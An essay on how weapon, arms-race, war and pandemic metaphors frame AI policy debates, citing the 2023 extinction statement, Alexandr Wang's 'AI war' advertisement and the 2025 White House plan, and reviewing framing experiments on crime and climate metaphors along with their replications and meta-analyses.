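# How weapon and warfare metaphors shape public reasoning about AI harms

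## What weapon and war metaphors say about AI

People who warn about artificial intelligence and people who want more of it often compare AI systems to nuclear bombs, the competition to build them to an arms race or a war, and the possible spread of their harms to a pandemic. These comparisons appear in open letters, advertisements, news reports and national strategies. Scholars of language, communication and law study them because they can influence policy. A government that believes it is fighting a war spends and regulates differently from one that believes it has a new industry.

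On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of human extinction from AI, alongside other large dangers "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Kevin Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories, including the heads of leading AI companies. They gave AI the same class of priority as pandemics and nuclear war, but did not claim that it works like a virus or a bomb. Within a day, the publicity went a little further and compared the size of the risks. The headline on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose wrote "on a par with".

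On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, bought a full-page ad in the *Washington Post*. It read, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). Six months later, the White House published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The introduction begins by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", includes the words "we won the space race", and ends with "our roadmap to victory".

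### Metaphors, analogies and frames

Wang's "AI war" is a metaphor, which describes one thing in terms of another. The source is the familiar thing the speaker borrows from, here war, and the target is the thing described, here the competition between the United States and China over AI. The mapping matches parts of the target to parts of the source: China to the enemy, the president to the commander, computing capacity to arms, and a lasting lead to victory. An entailment is a conclusion about the target that seems to follow because it holds for the source. Countries at war don't share research with the enemy, and they accept burdens they would refuse in peacetime, but calling the competition a war doesn't show that either should hold for AI.

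An analogy is an explicit comparison offered as a reason for a conclusion. Wang would have made an analogy by arguing that Washington should ration advanced chips because it rationed rubber in 1942. A critic could then check each similarity, such as whether chips are scarce in the way rubber was. Nobody can do that with "the AI war" until someone spells out which parts of AI correspond to which parts of a war.

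A frame, which is broader than either, is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some problems, causes, judgments or remedies over others. Wang could have framed AI as a contest with China without a metaphor, by writing only about Chinese spending. A framing effect is the measured difference in judgment between people given different presentations of the same issue. To test for one, a researcher would show half a sample "America must win the AI war" and the other half "America should keep its lead in AI", then ask everyone the same question about regulation.

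The idea that metaphors are more than decoration owes much to *Metaphors we live by* (Lakoff and Johnson, 2003; first published in 1980), which argues that metaphor belongs first to thought and action and only second to language. Its opening example is that English speakers understand argument as war. They attack positions, defend claims, win and lose, and they behave accordingly. In a culture that understood argument as a dance, participants would try to perform well together, and an English speaker might not recognise this as arguing. Each metaphor draws attention to some aspects of its target and away from others. Someone trying to demolish an opponent's case easily forgets that the opponent is also giving up time in an effort to be understood. A metaphor also never fits its target completely. People "spend" time, for example, but they cannot keep it in a bank or get it back.

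One of Lakoff and Johnson's political examples is close to the AI case. Faced with the energy crisis of the 1970s, President Jimmy Carter declared "the moral equivalent of war". Lakoff and Johnson wrote that the phrase brought with it an enemy, a threat to national security, a new chain of command and calls for sacrifice. Cartoonists drew the enemy in Arab headdress. The energy analyst Amory Lovins was asking at the time what kind of energy the country ought to use, but that question had no obvious place in a war for supply. Lakoff and Johnson concluded that the metaphor licensed policy change, and they quoted the linguist Charlotte Linde's remark that "people in power get to impose their metaphors".

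Lakoff and Johnson persuasively describe how the vocabulary fits together, but their account is weaker evidence about how people think because, as they acknowledged, it rests largely on linguistic examples. A person can "attack" an argument without thinking of armies, and Carter's phrase may have followed from a policy already chosen. Only experiments can establish whether such metaphors shape reasoning, and psychologists have since run many.

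Communication research supplies a more practical tool. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient to promote one or more of four things: a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American news. Journalists using it identified a foreign civil war as a problem, blamed communist rebels for it, condemned the rebels' actions as atheistic aggression, and endorsed American support for the other side.

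The letter to Trump that Wang published with the advertisement, on Scale AI's website, fits the same headings. The problem is that American leadership in AI is at risk. The causes are Chinese government spending on putting AI to use, which Wang said was about ten times the American level, and a poorly allocated American budget. The remedy is a five-step programme. Wang conveyed the moral judgment mostly through the word "adversaries", which is consistent with Entman's account because a frame need not contain all four parts.

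Entman also located frames in four places: the communicator, the text, the receiver and the wider culture. A frame can pass from one to the next or stop along the way. Wang's frame reached the press. A month after the advertisement, Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025) opened with "The war for AI dominance" in the reporter's own voice and mentioned the advertisement a few lines later. Readers may not have adopted the frame, though, because, as Entman warned, finding a frame in a text does not guarantee its influence on the audience. Much criticism of war language about AI does not check for that influence.

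### Four families of comparison

Most weapon and war comparisons belong to one of four families. The table lists the roles each family usually assigns. It describes what follows if someone takes the comparison seriously, not what audiences have been found to conclude.

| Comparison | Part played by AI | The danger | Who acts | The remedy that seems natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon of mass destruction (WMD): a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon | The weapon | AI itself, and its spread to more hands | Governments, through treaties | Limits on who may build it, inspection, control of key materials |
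| Arms race | The arms that rivals pile up | The rival's lead, or the race itself | Rival states | Build faster, or agree on limits |
| War against an enemy | The means of winning | The enemy country | The state as commander, with industry behind it | Money, energy, speed, sacrifice |
| Pandemic | The pathogen | Spread that nobody intends and no border stops | Public agencies, across countries | Early warning, preparation, containment |

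AI's role depends on the comparison. In the WMD and pandemic comparisons, AI is the threat, and the obvious response is to restrain it. In the war comparison, China is the threat and AI is the protection against it, so the obvious response is to build more AI. Two people can therefore both talk about AI in terms of mortal danger and want opposite laws.

The arms race metaphor can support either faster development or a treaty, depending on whether the speaker fears losing the race or the race itself. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement, used a nuclear comparison to call for cooperation. In the center's release, Hendrycks argued that the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and that AI needs the same level of effort. Hendrycks used a pandemic comparison to argue about timing, saying that few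 people thought about pandemics before COVID-19, so it is not too early to set up institutions for AI. Both are analogies in the strict sense, and a sceptic can check them against history.

Speakers also switch between families of metaphor without saying so. A plain race has a winner and losers but no casualties, and the White House chose the space race as its precedent. But at the plan's launch on 23 July 2025, the president's AI adviser David Sacks, who had signed its introduction, spoke of an "AI arms race" and called the consequences of losing "unthinkable" (Fortune, 2025). Race language was common well before then. In June 2021, the European Parliament briefing *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* had already raised the concern that such metaphors emphasise competition over cooperation.

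### Telling literal from metaphorical

Some talk of AI and weapons is literal. An AI system that steers an armed drone is part of a weapon, and a chatbot that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen raises a weapons problem. The White House plan addresses such cases in its sections on AI in the Department of Defense and on biosecurity. "AI is a nuclear weapon," however, is a metaphor. A language model has no warhead or blast radius, so the claim can only mean that AI resembles a nuclear weapon in some respect, which the speaker still has to specify.

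The Pragglejaz Group (2007), a team of metaphor researchers, proposed a procedure for sorting such cases word by word. The analyst reads the whole text, divides it into words or fixed phrases, and works out what each one means in context. The analyst then checks whether the word has a more basic meaning in other contexts, one that is more concrete, more precise, older or closer to bodily action. The word is metaphorical if the two meanings contrast but the reader can understand the contextual meaning by comparing it with the basic one. "War" in Wang's advertisement is clearly metaphorical, because its basic meaning is armed fighting and its meaning in context is rivalry over investment and technical skill. "Weapon" is literal when it refers to an armed drone, because the two meanings are the same.

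Words often pass this test. In *Metaphor in usage*, Steen, Dorst and colleagues (2010) applied a variant of the procedure to four samples of British English, each of about 47,000 words, and found roughly one metaphor-related word in every seven and a half. A critic therefore learns very little from just finding war metaphors in a speech about AI.

The procedure is harder to apply to "arms race", which is literal if two armies are buying AI-guided missiles in response to each other and metaphorical if two companies are releasing chatbots. A rougher test is to ask who would be hurt, by what means, and by whom. If the answer is a deliberate attack, with explosives or germs or by breaking into a hospital's computers, the claim is about weapons and military evidence can settle it. If the answer is lost sales or another country's technical standards, the speaker is using a metaphor. The test leaves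 out one important case, an AI system that escaped human control. "Weapon" would be the wrong word for it because nobody would be aiming it, but it might do enormous damage and could be worse than most weapons. Calling a comparison metaphorical therefore doesn't mean the danger is small.

Wang's letter moves from nearly literal claims to a war metaphor. Wang first writes that the country is in "a new kind of technological arms race" and that Scale AI supports the Department of Defense. By the next paragraph the subject is "the AI war", and Wang lists five steps "toward victory". One was for the government to divide its AI spending as industry does, with about 60% for computing, 30% for data and 10% for algorithms. The others were reviewing rules that affect the AI workforce, making federal agencies "AI-ready" by 2027, making energy cheaper, and regulating AI sector by sector with testing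 of the most advanced models. Almost all of this is civilian policy, which a reader could support without believing in any war. Even a reader who firmly believes in the Chinese military threat could doubt that it calls for a review of workforce rules.

A fair reply is that Wang, as Albergotti noted, has long warned that a Chinese lead in AI could become a military advantage and make an actual war more likely. Electricity and skilled labour have also mattered as much as guns in real wars. But this reply works only if someone shows how each measure contributes to military strength, and the phrase "AI war" lets a writer skip that explanation. The phrase also settles priorities in advance. Wang ranked them openly when he told Albergotti, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

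### War among the other comparisons

War is one source among dozens. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on law and AI, collected 55 analogies in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and sorted them into five themes:

- what AI is, such as a brain, a black box or an alien
- how it works, such as an agent or a "stochastic parrot"
- how people relate to it, such as a tool, an animal or a slave
- what it is for, such as an adviser, a judge or the new electricity
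- what its side effects are, such as pollution or a catastrophe

Two entries in Maas's list name weapons, both under what AI is for. One compares AI to a weapon, from killer robots to weapons of mass destruction, and points policymakers toward the laws of war, proliferation and terrorism. The other compares it to a critical strategic asset like nuclear weapons, and points them toward geopolitics and races between states. The list has no entry for the pandemic, and the nearest is AI as a toxin in the supply of information. It has none for "the AI war" either, probably because Maas was collecting answers to the question of what AI is like, and Wang's phrase compares the competition over AI to a war. Studies of news coverage do find that comparison. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview on the blog Making Science Public, reports that journalists have described AI development as a war, a race and even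 a dance.

Maas held that a metaphor or analogy cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems too lenient, because Maas also warned in the same review that analogies can mislead by attributing to a technology characteristics it does not have, which seems to be a way of being wrong.

The review also distinguishes five stages at which comparisons can affect policy. First, they can influence what gets invented. Some historians argue that engineers kept faith with electric cars in the early 2000s partly because they had come to think of them as computers on wheels. Second, comparisons can determine which scholars study a technology and what methods they use. Third, they can help set the agenda, as when campaigners won bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines by emphasizing the injuries, an approach that did less for the campaign against killer robots. Fourth, they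 can enter policy while officials are drafting it. A proposal for an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, implies a comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Fifth, lawyers and judges routinely reason by analogy. Legal scholars have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in combat, and each comparison leads to a different conclusion about whether the laws of war permit autonomous weapons.

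The case nearest to AI is "cyberspace". For more than a decade, the American military treated the internet as another domain of conflict beside land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this framing enlarged the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. That account is plausible, but foreign governments were also breaking into American networks in those years, so no one can determine how much of Cyber Command's creation was due to the metaphor rather than the break-ins.

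## How much metaphors change people's judgments

Psychologists can separate the effect of a metaphor from the effect of events, which historians of Cyber Command cannot do. They have done this most thoroughly with metaphors for crime, where two research teams reached opposite conclusions using nearly the same text.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" Addison and "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The other half read that it was a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. The rest of the report, including the crime figures, was the same for both groups. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

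The prediction came from a survey of 28 people about literal beasts and viruses. People who imagined a wild animal loose in a city wanted to hunt it down and cage or kill it. People who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, through vaccines, hygiene and public education. If readers reason about crime in the same way, those who see it described as a beast should ask for police and prisons, and those who see it described as a virus should ask for better schools and more jobs.

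Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement and reform. Enforcement was the more popular remedy in both groups, but 74% of students who read the beast version proposed it, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version. When the students underlined the part of the report that had influenced them most, only 3% chose the metaphor. Most chose the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions.

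Four more experiments, with paid American volunteers online, narrowed down the cause. In one, the reports differed by a single word in the opening sentence ("Crime is a beast" or "a virus"), and the gap was still 17 percentage points. In another, people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either metaphor. Their remedies did not differ, so thinking of animals or disease was not enough alone. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people which part of city life they would investigate before giving advice, 40% of the beast readers chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the virus readers. That difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first. They concluded that a metaphor works by changing how people understand what they read next.

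Their boldest claim was that the metaphor mattered more than party affiliation. Across the online experiments, 48% of Republicans favoured enforcement, compared with 40% of everyone else. That eight-point difference was smaller than the 18 to 22 points by which the metaphor had shifted answers.

Free answers may capture only the first idea that comes to mind, whereas voters usually compare proposals that somebody else has written. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) therefore had 939 people choose the best of four or five programmes. Two were clearly enforcement (more street patrols and longer prison sentences) and two were clearly reform (education, and welfare and jobs). The fifth, offered in two of the three experiments, combined neighbourhood watches with community outreach. Of the people who read the beast metaphor, 42% chose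 an enforcement programme, compared with 31% of those who read the virus metaphor.

The metaphor still had an effect, but a smaller one. In the same three experiments, 55% of Republicans chose enforcement, compared with about a third of Democrats and independents. Party therefore made about twice as much difference as the metaphor, a reversal of the earlier result.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also tested whether people had to notice the metaphor to be influenced by it. In two of the experiments, they later showed people the opening sentence with the key word missing, and 47% could fill it in. Those who had forgotten the word made choices that fitted the metaphor 56% of the time, compared with 54% for those who remembered it. About half of all choices would fit by chance. Forgetting the word therefore made no difference, though the metaphor influenced few people in either group.

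### A failure to repeat the result

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, found three weaknesses in this design. It had no version without a metaphor, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both had influenced people. The report also contained other figurative phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have influenced them too. Nobody had asked the participants for their views before they read the report.

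They ran four experiments to fill these gaps, one with 253 people in the Netherlands and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 people in the United States. A third of the participants read that crime was "a problem". Half the texts kept the other figurative phrases and half replaced them with plainer ones. In the first two experiments, people ranked the five programmes before and after reading. Each person's score was the number of enforcement programmes in their top two.

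The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments, with or without the supporting phrases. Steen and colleagues made the last experiment large because they calculated that they needed at least 967 people for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. The average scores in that experiment were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the plain word "problem".

Average scores rose between the rankings made before and after reading the report, whatever its wording, from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. Steen and colleagues suggested that reading about crime makes people favour tougher measures, and other research on crime in the media is consistent with this. But every participant read the report, so the study had no comparison group. The question also changed, from the country's top ten cities to one city with a sudden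 crime problem. Still, if reading about crime does have this effect, an alarming account of any danger could change people's preferred remedy without a metaphor.

### What the dispute turns on

Much of the disagreement is about neighbourhood watches. In 2011, 35 raters placed them slightly on the enforcement side, at 59 on a scale from 0 (all reform) to 100 (all enforcement). For their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) asked 242 new raters, who put them at 37. Ratings of the other four programmes hardly changed. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then combined part of the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues with a new one of their own, for a total of 876 people. With neighbourhood watches counted as reform, 34.0% of the beast readers and 29.6% of the virus readers chose enforcement, a difference that was statistically significant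 after adjusting for factors such as party and age. Under the old classification, the virus metaphor seemed to make people more favourable to enforcement than the beast metaphor did.

That is weak evidence that the effect had been there all along. Nearly all of the effect came from the disputed programme, which 32% of virus readers and 20% of beast readers put first. Spending on welfare and jobs, which should appeal to virus readers, was somewhat more popular with beast readers. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had a good reason for the new classification, but adopted it after the old one had failed.

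Their other new experiment is better evidence because it left out neighbourhood watches. It offered 521 people a choice between more street patrols and education reform. Among the beast readers, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the virus readers. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold.

The teams also disagreed about statistics. Steen and colleagues averaged each person's top two choices, while Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued that people think hardest about their first choice and that averages are poorly suited to such data. This disagreement probably matters less, since Steen and colleagues also analysed first choices alone, under the old classification, and found no effect.

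It is unclear whether a metaphor can have a neutral version. In a survey for the 2015 reply, people rated how severe each opening sentence made crime sound, on a scale of about 100 points. The sentence with "problem" scored 58, while those with "beast" and "virus" scored close to 80. Replacing a metaphor with a plain word therefore also changes the tone. Any test of "the AI war" against "AI competition" has the same difficulty, because the first phrase is more alarming as well as more metaphorical. A researcher could match the tone with a phrase like "dangerous AI competition". Thibodeau and Boroditsky tried this with "horrific problem", which sounded as severe as the metaphors but was a much more common way to talk about crime.

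*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) did not settle the matter. It returned to the original free-answer format with 115 people, most of them university students. Christmann and Göhring described the result as a successful replication, and the answers did lean in the predicted direction. But they excluded 30 answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally, and they used a one-tailed test, which makes significance easier to reach because it counts only differences in the predicted direction. When they followed the original procedure and included the mixed answers, the difference was no longer significant. The entry *Metaphors We Think With* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only this study and records it as successful, based on its abstract. The entry omits the work by Steen and colleagues, perhaps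 because they were following up the 2013 paper.

The table gives the share of people who preferred enforcement. The percentages for Steen and colleagues use first choices and the older classification, and the German percentages leave out mixed answers.

| Experiment | People | Task | After "beast" | After "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, students | 485 | Write a remedy | 74% | 56% |
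| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one-word version | 253 | Write a remedy | 71% | 54% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013, three experiments | 939 | Choose from four or five | 42% | 31% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment | 1,026, a third of whom read "problem" | Rank five | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two options | 521 | Choose from two | 61% | 53% |
| Christmann and Göhring, 2016 | 85 | Write a remedy | 43% | 24% |

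The differences are largest in studies where people wrote their own remedies and in studies with small samples. Describing crime as a beast rather than a virus probably does change which remedies people favor, but by less than ten percentage points when they choose from a list, an effect small enough that an experiment with a few hundred people would often miss it.

### The average across many experiments

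Researchers have also combined many experiments in meta-analyses, which average the effects and give more weight to the more precise studies. The earliest large one covered experiments from 1983 to 2000 and found metaphorical messages more persuasive than literal ones. Another, covering 2001 to 2015, found the same, with an average correlation of r = 0.09 and a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.12. A correlation of 0 would mean the metaphor made no difference, and 1 would mean it alone determined how persuasive the message was.

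Psychologists often convert r into d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of individual answers). For groups of equal size, d = 2r / √(1 − r²), so an r of 0.09 is a d of about 0.18. By convention, a d of around 0.2 or below is small.

Suppose 100 people read a message with a metaphor, 100 read it without one, and all 200 are then ranked by how much they agree with it. If the metaphor had no effect, about 50 people from each group would be in the top half. With r = 0.09, the expected numbers are 54.5 from the metaphor group and 45.5 from the other. The two-option crime experiment also had an effect size of 0.09 on an equivalent scale, and 54.4% of people in it chose the policy that fitted their metaphor.

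The meta-analysis closest to debates about AI policy pooled 91 experiments on political topics from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants. It included only experiments that compared a metaphor with a non-metaphorical version, which excluded the 2011 crime study. The average effect was d = 0.11, or roughly 53 people against 47 in the imaginary line. Effects were larger on beliefs, such as who is to blame or how great a threat is (d = 0.29), than on attitudes, such as support for a policy (d = 0.10). Metaphors had no clear effect on what people intended to do, although only ten experiments measured this.

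That average combines two kinds of experiment with very different effects. In 55 of them, the researchers changed metaphorical words, for example by putting "battle" and "attack" into a text about politics, and the effect was only 0.04, or 51 people against 49. In the other 36, a metaphorical idea organised the whole message, with or without metaphorical words, and the effect was 0.22, or about 55 against 45. For instance, news that covers an election entirely through the candidates' tactics presents it as a military campaign even if the word "war" never appears.

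By this measure, changing "AI competition" to "AI war" in an otherwise identical article should change readers' judgments very little. An article entirely about whether America or China is ahead could change them more, even without the word "race". But metaphor may not explain the larger figure. The analysts classified ideas as metaphorical mainly by the name of the frame, such as "game" or "conflict". An article about campaign tactics also gives readers different information from one about the candidates' policies, and that alone could change their minds.

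Both averages may also be slightly too high. In the political meta-analysis, smaller experiments tended to show larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. Experiments in journals averaged 0.13, compared with 0.05 for those in dissertations, conference papers and books, though that difference could be due to chance. A statistical correction for missing studies did not change the overall average.

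Political framing in general has somewhat larger effects. Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 experiments on political framing in *Real, but Limited* (2020) and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but almost none on behaviour.

Even a small effect can matter when a vote is close or when millions of people hear the same phrase. These experiments mostly measure one exposure to one text, and a national debate repeats its metaphors for years. Repeating a metaphor within a text, however, has not strengthened its effect much. In two experiments with 354 and 361 people, researchers added more and more sentences that continued the beast or virus metaphor. *New article on the role of extendedness in metaphorical framing* (van den Heerik, 2015), a summary of this research, reports that the data gave only limited support to the idea that longer metaphors have stronger effects. In one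 experiment, the trend was towards measures that did *not* fit the metaphor.

### How a metaphor could change a judgment

*The Psychology of Framing*, a long review by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), sorts the possible explanations into cognitive, emotional and social ones.

The main cognitive explanation is that messages leave most things out, and a metaphor may help people fill the gaps from what they already know. People do this without metaphors too. If Isabel orders a burger in a restaurant and sends it back, readers assume there was a menu and a bill, which they wouldn't assume at a friend's barbecue. With a metaphor, a reader who knows little about crime policy but a fair amount about dangerous animals can base a plan for crime on how people deal with the animals. This would explain why the metaphor had to come first in the Addison report, where phrases such as "obvious vulnerabilities"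 mean different things for a city facing a predator and a city with an infection.

A frame can also change how much weight people give to things they already care about. In an experiment that Flusberg and colleagues describe, the political scientists Nelson, Clawson and Oxley gave students a news story about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. Students whose story focused on free speech were more tolerant of the rally than those whose story focused on public safety. The difference depended on how important each student considered free speech and public order after reading the story. Someone who values both safety and commercial freedom might respond similarly to competing descriptions of AI, without learning anything new about it.

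The emotional explanation is that words evoke feelings, which people use as a shortcut to a decision. For example, Americans expressed more negative attitudes to immigration after reading about "illegal aliens" than after reading about "noncitizens". Metaphors of bombs and plagues could plausibly work the same way, but the review's main examples are group labels and descriptions of gains and losses. These examples show that loaded language affects people's judgments, but not specifically that metaphors do.

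According to the social explanation, listeners infer things about a speaker from their choice of words. Flusberg and colleagues cite a study in which conservatives became less opposed to an environmental policy because its wording led them to think a fellow conservative had proposed it. In another, forceful language made a trusted source more persuasive and a distrusted source less so. On this account, readers infer from "America must win the AI war" what sort of person Alexandr Wang is and what he probably wants, and they agree or disagree partly on that basis.

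At the start of their 2013 paper on crime metaphors, Thibodeau and Boroditsky told 226 people that one city official called crime a beast and another called it a virus, and asked them to guess which programme each official supported. People assigned an enforcement programme to the "beast" official 87% of the time and to the "virus" official 40% of the time, a gap of 47 points. Thibodeau and Boroditsky used this result for another purpose, but it can be compared with the 11-point shift that the same words caused in other people's own preferences. The guessing task put the two metaphors side by side, which must have sharpened the contrast. Even so, people seem to infer a speaker's policy from a metaphor much more readily than they adopt it.

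These explanations can all be true, but they lead to different predictions. If metaphors mainly fill gaps in knowledge, they should influence people who know little about a subject. If they mainly identify the speaker, the same phrase should attract one audience and put off another.

### What weakens the effect

People's existing opinions are the most obvious limit on a metaphor's effect. In the first two experiments by Steen and colleagues, people who ranked an enforcement programme first before reading had about 7 times the odds of other participants of doing so afterwards in the Netherlands, and 14 times the odds in the United States.

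Knowledge also seems to limit the effect of metaphors. Christmann and Göhring report that in their other research on German politics, metaphors about subjects such as the refugee crisis affected only people who knew little about those subjects. That fits the gap-filling explanation and suggests that metaphors have the most influence when the subject is new and technical. It also makes the crime experiments an imperfect guide to AI policy, since almost everyone has views on crime and far fewer people have settled views on policies such as the licensing of AI developers. The results may not apply to the officials who write AI rules either, because they know more than the students and online volunteers in these experiments but also hear the metaphors far more often.

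Partisanship can block a metaphor's effect altogether. In the 2013 experiments, the beast metaphor made Democrats and independents 12 to 13 points more likely to choose enforcement, while Republicans became 3 points less likely. There were only 155 Republicans, too few to establish the difference without adding the earlier data. Thibodeau and Boroditsky doubted that Republicans resist framing in general. In an older study by other researchers, Republicans were much more willing to support a carbon charge when it was called an "offset" rather than a "tax", while the name made no difference to Democrats. People probably resist a frame most on issues where their party already has a position.

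*When figurative frames decrease political persuasion*, by Boeynaems, Burgers and Konijn, reports two experiments, with 411 and 407 people, that tested right-wing statements against immigration with and without metaphor and exaggeration. Responses varied among voters, and the figurative versions could be less persuasive than the plain ones. This is easier to explain if people use the words to identify the speaker than if the words only fill gaps in their knowledge.

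Competing frames also limit a metaphor's effect. Most experiments show each person a single frame, but in a real debate an opponent soon offers a different one. Amsalem and Zoizner found only small effects in the more realistic experiments where people saw rival frames. People who follow AI news hear AI described as a war with China, a bomb and the new electricity, sometimes in the same week.

Much less is known about how long the effect lasts. In the crime experiments, people answered within minutes of reading, and the political meta-analysis used only the first measurement when researchers had taken several. The effect may fade by the next day. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggested in 2011 that it might instead grow, because people who had read crime described as a beast also looked for more information about police and prisons. They did not follow participants long enough to find out.

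Besides the crime studies, researchers have run similar experiments with war metaphors for climate change and cancer, and some with messages about AI.

### Why text analysts report stronger effects

Scholars who study political metaphors by reading speeches and newspapers usually describe far larger effects than these numbers. Boeynaems, Burgers and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion*, reviewed 109 studies to compare critical discourse analysis, which examines how texts express and support power, with research that measures people's responses. The critical discourse analysts typically reported strong effects in the direction of the metaphor, while the researchers who measured responses found weaker and less consistent ones.

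Part of the difference arises because the analysts' metaphors were more negative and extreme, and more often came from real events. Experimenters tend to use milder wording and sometimes an invented city, partly because they need two texts that are identical except for the metaphor. A sentence like "Crime is a virus ravaging the city of Addison" is a poor substitute for a year of speeches by a president, so the experiments could well underestimate how much a determined politician can change people's judgments.

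The methods also differ, which Boeynaems and colleagues thought might explain some of the gap. An analyst who finds war metaphors in a speech and matching policies afterwards, as with Carter's energy policy, cannot tell whether the metaphors persuaded people or merely suited a decision already made. In an experiment, participants are randomly assigned to read different versions, and the results can also show no effect, as Steen and colleagues found four times.

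## What war language does to urgency and choice of remedy

War language is a good test of this disagreement because critics have predicted its effects in detail and experimenters have checked several of the predictions. Most of the predictions come from mapping the features of a war onto another problem. A war has an enemy, fronts, weapons, sacrifices at home, emergency government powers and, for one side, a victory.

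In early 2020, politicians used all six parts of the war metaphor to talk about COVID-19. The examples in the table come from *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi, 2021), and the last column lists their implications.

| Part of the war | Example from the pandemic | Conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Boris Johnson, British prime minister: "This enemy can be deadly" | The danger is urgent and frightening |
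| Fronts | Giuseppe Conte, Italian prime minister, on people fighting "in the trenches of the hospitals" | Effort belongs where the fighting is, and losses there are unavoidable |
| Weapons | Domenico Arcuri, Italy's emergency commissioner: "we have to find the weapons" | The remedy is something powerful to use against the enemy |
| Sacrifice | Mario Draghi, former head of the European Central Bank: "mobilize accordingly" | Everyone should accept burdens |
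| Emergency powers | Matteo Salvini, Italian opposition leader: "war measures must be adopted" | Leaders may set aside ordinary rights and procedures |
| Victory | Xi Jinping, who vowed to win a "people's war" | The problem will end, and one side will have lost |

### The enemy and the sense of urgency

People may feel more urgency when they read about a war on climate change than when they read about the issue of climate change, because a war implies an enemy, which may be more alarming than an issue. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) tested this in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, using a short invented article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. About 3,000 Americans took part online, according to an account in The Conversation. Some read about a "war against" climate change, some about a "race against" it, and some about the "issue" of climate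 change. The war version had the country "combat" excessive energy use, while the race version had it "go after" the problem. The researchers also varied the target date, which was 2025 for some readers and 2115 for others.

People who read the war version saw more urgency and risk in climate change than people who read the race version, and they were more willing to change their behaviour to save energy. They also agreed more with the evidence that global warming is real and human-caused. The differences in urgency, perceived risk and willingness to act held whether the deadline was near or distant. Readers of the plain version tended to fall between the other two groups.

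The main contrast is therefore between two metaphors, and part of it may come from "race" making the subject seem less grave, not only from "war" making it seem graver. Flusberg and colleagues suggested that war reminds people of death, destruction and the cost of defeat, whereas a runner can lose a race without anyone getting hurt. This matters for AI because officials and journalists use "war" and "race" almost interchangeably. In a sample of 3,000, however, even a slight difference can be statistically reliable, so the result doesn't prove that the choice of word matters much in practice.

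The texts also differed in what they literally claimed. The plain version mentioned the "use" of natural resources, and the war version mentioned their "destruction", which is more serious. Some of the added urgency could have come from that difference.

Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025), in *The climate battle in America*, later tested whether the war version works through fear. They recruited 63 Democrats and 63 Republicans and gave half the war article and half the plain one. To sharpen the contrast, they removed exclamation marks from the plain text and added some to the war text, along with the sentence "We must keep the enemy away from us!" Everyone answered questions about fear and support for climate action before and after reading.

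On a fear scale from 8 to 48, the average rose from 11.7 to 13.6 among people who read the war article and from 12.0 to 12.8 among those who read the plain one. Gaele and colleagues concluded that war language induces fear because only the first rise was statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, because the better test compares the two groups with each other after reading, and a gap as large as theirs would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

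Support for climate action, on a scale with a maximum of 42, rose from 28.9 to 29.6 in the war group and fell from 29.4 to 29.2 in the plain group. The gap between those changes, about one point, was just short of statistical significance. Nearly all of that gap came from Democrats, who became more supportive without becoming significantly more afraid. Republicans became more afraid but hardly changed their views. Fear therefore doesn't seem to explain the change in support, although each combination of party and article had only 31 or 32 people, too few to be sure.

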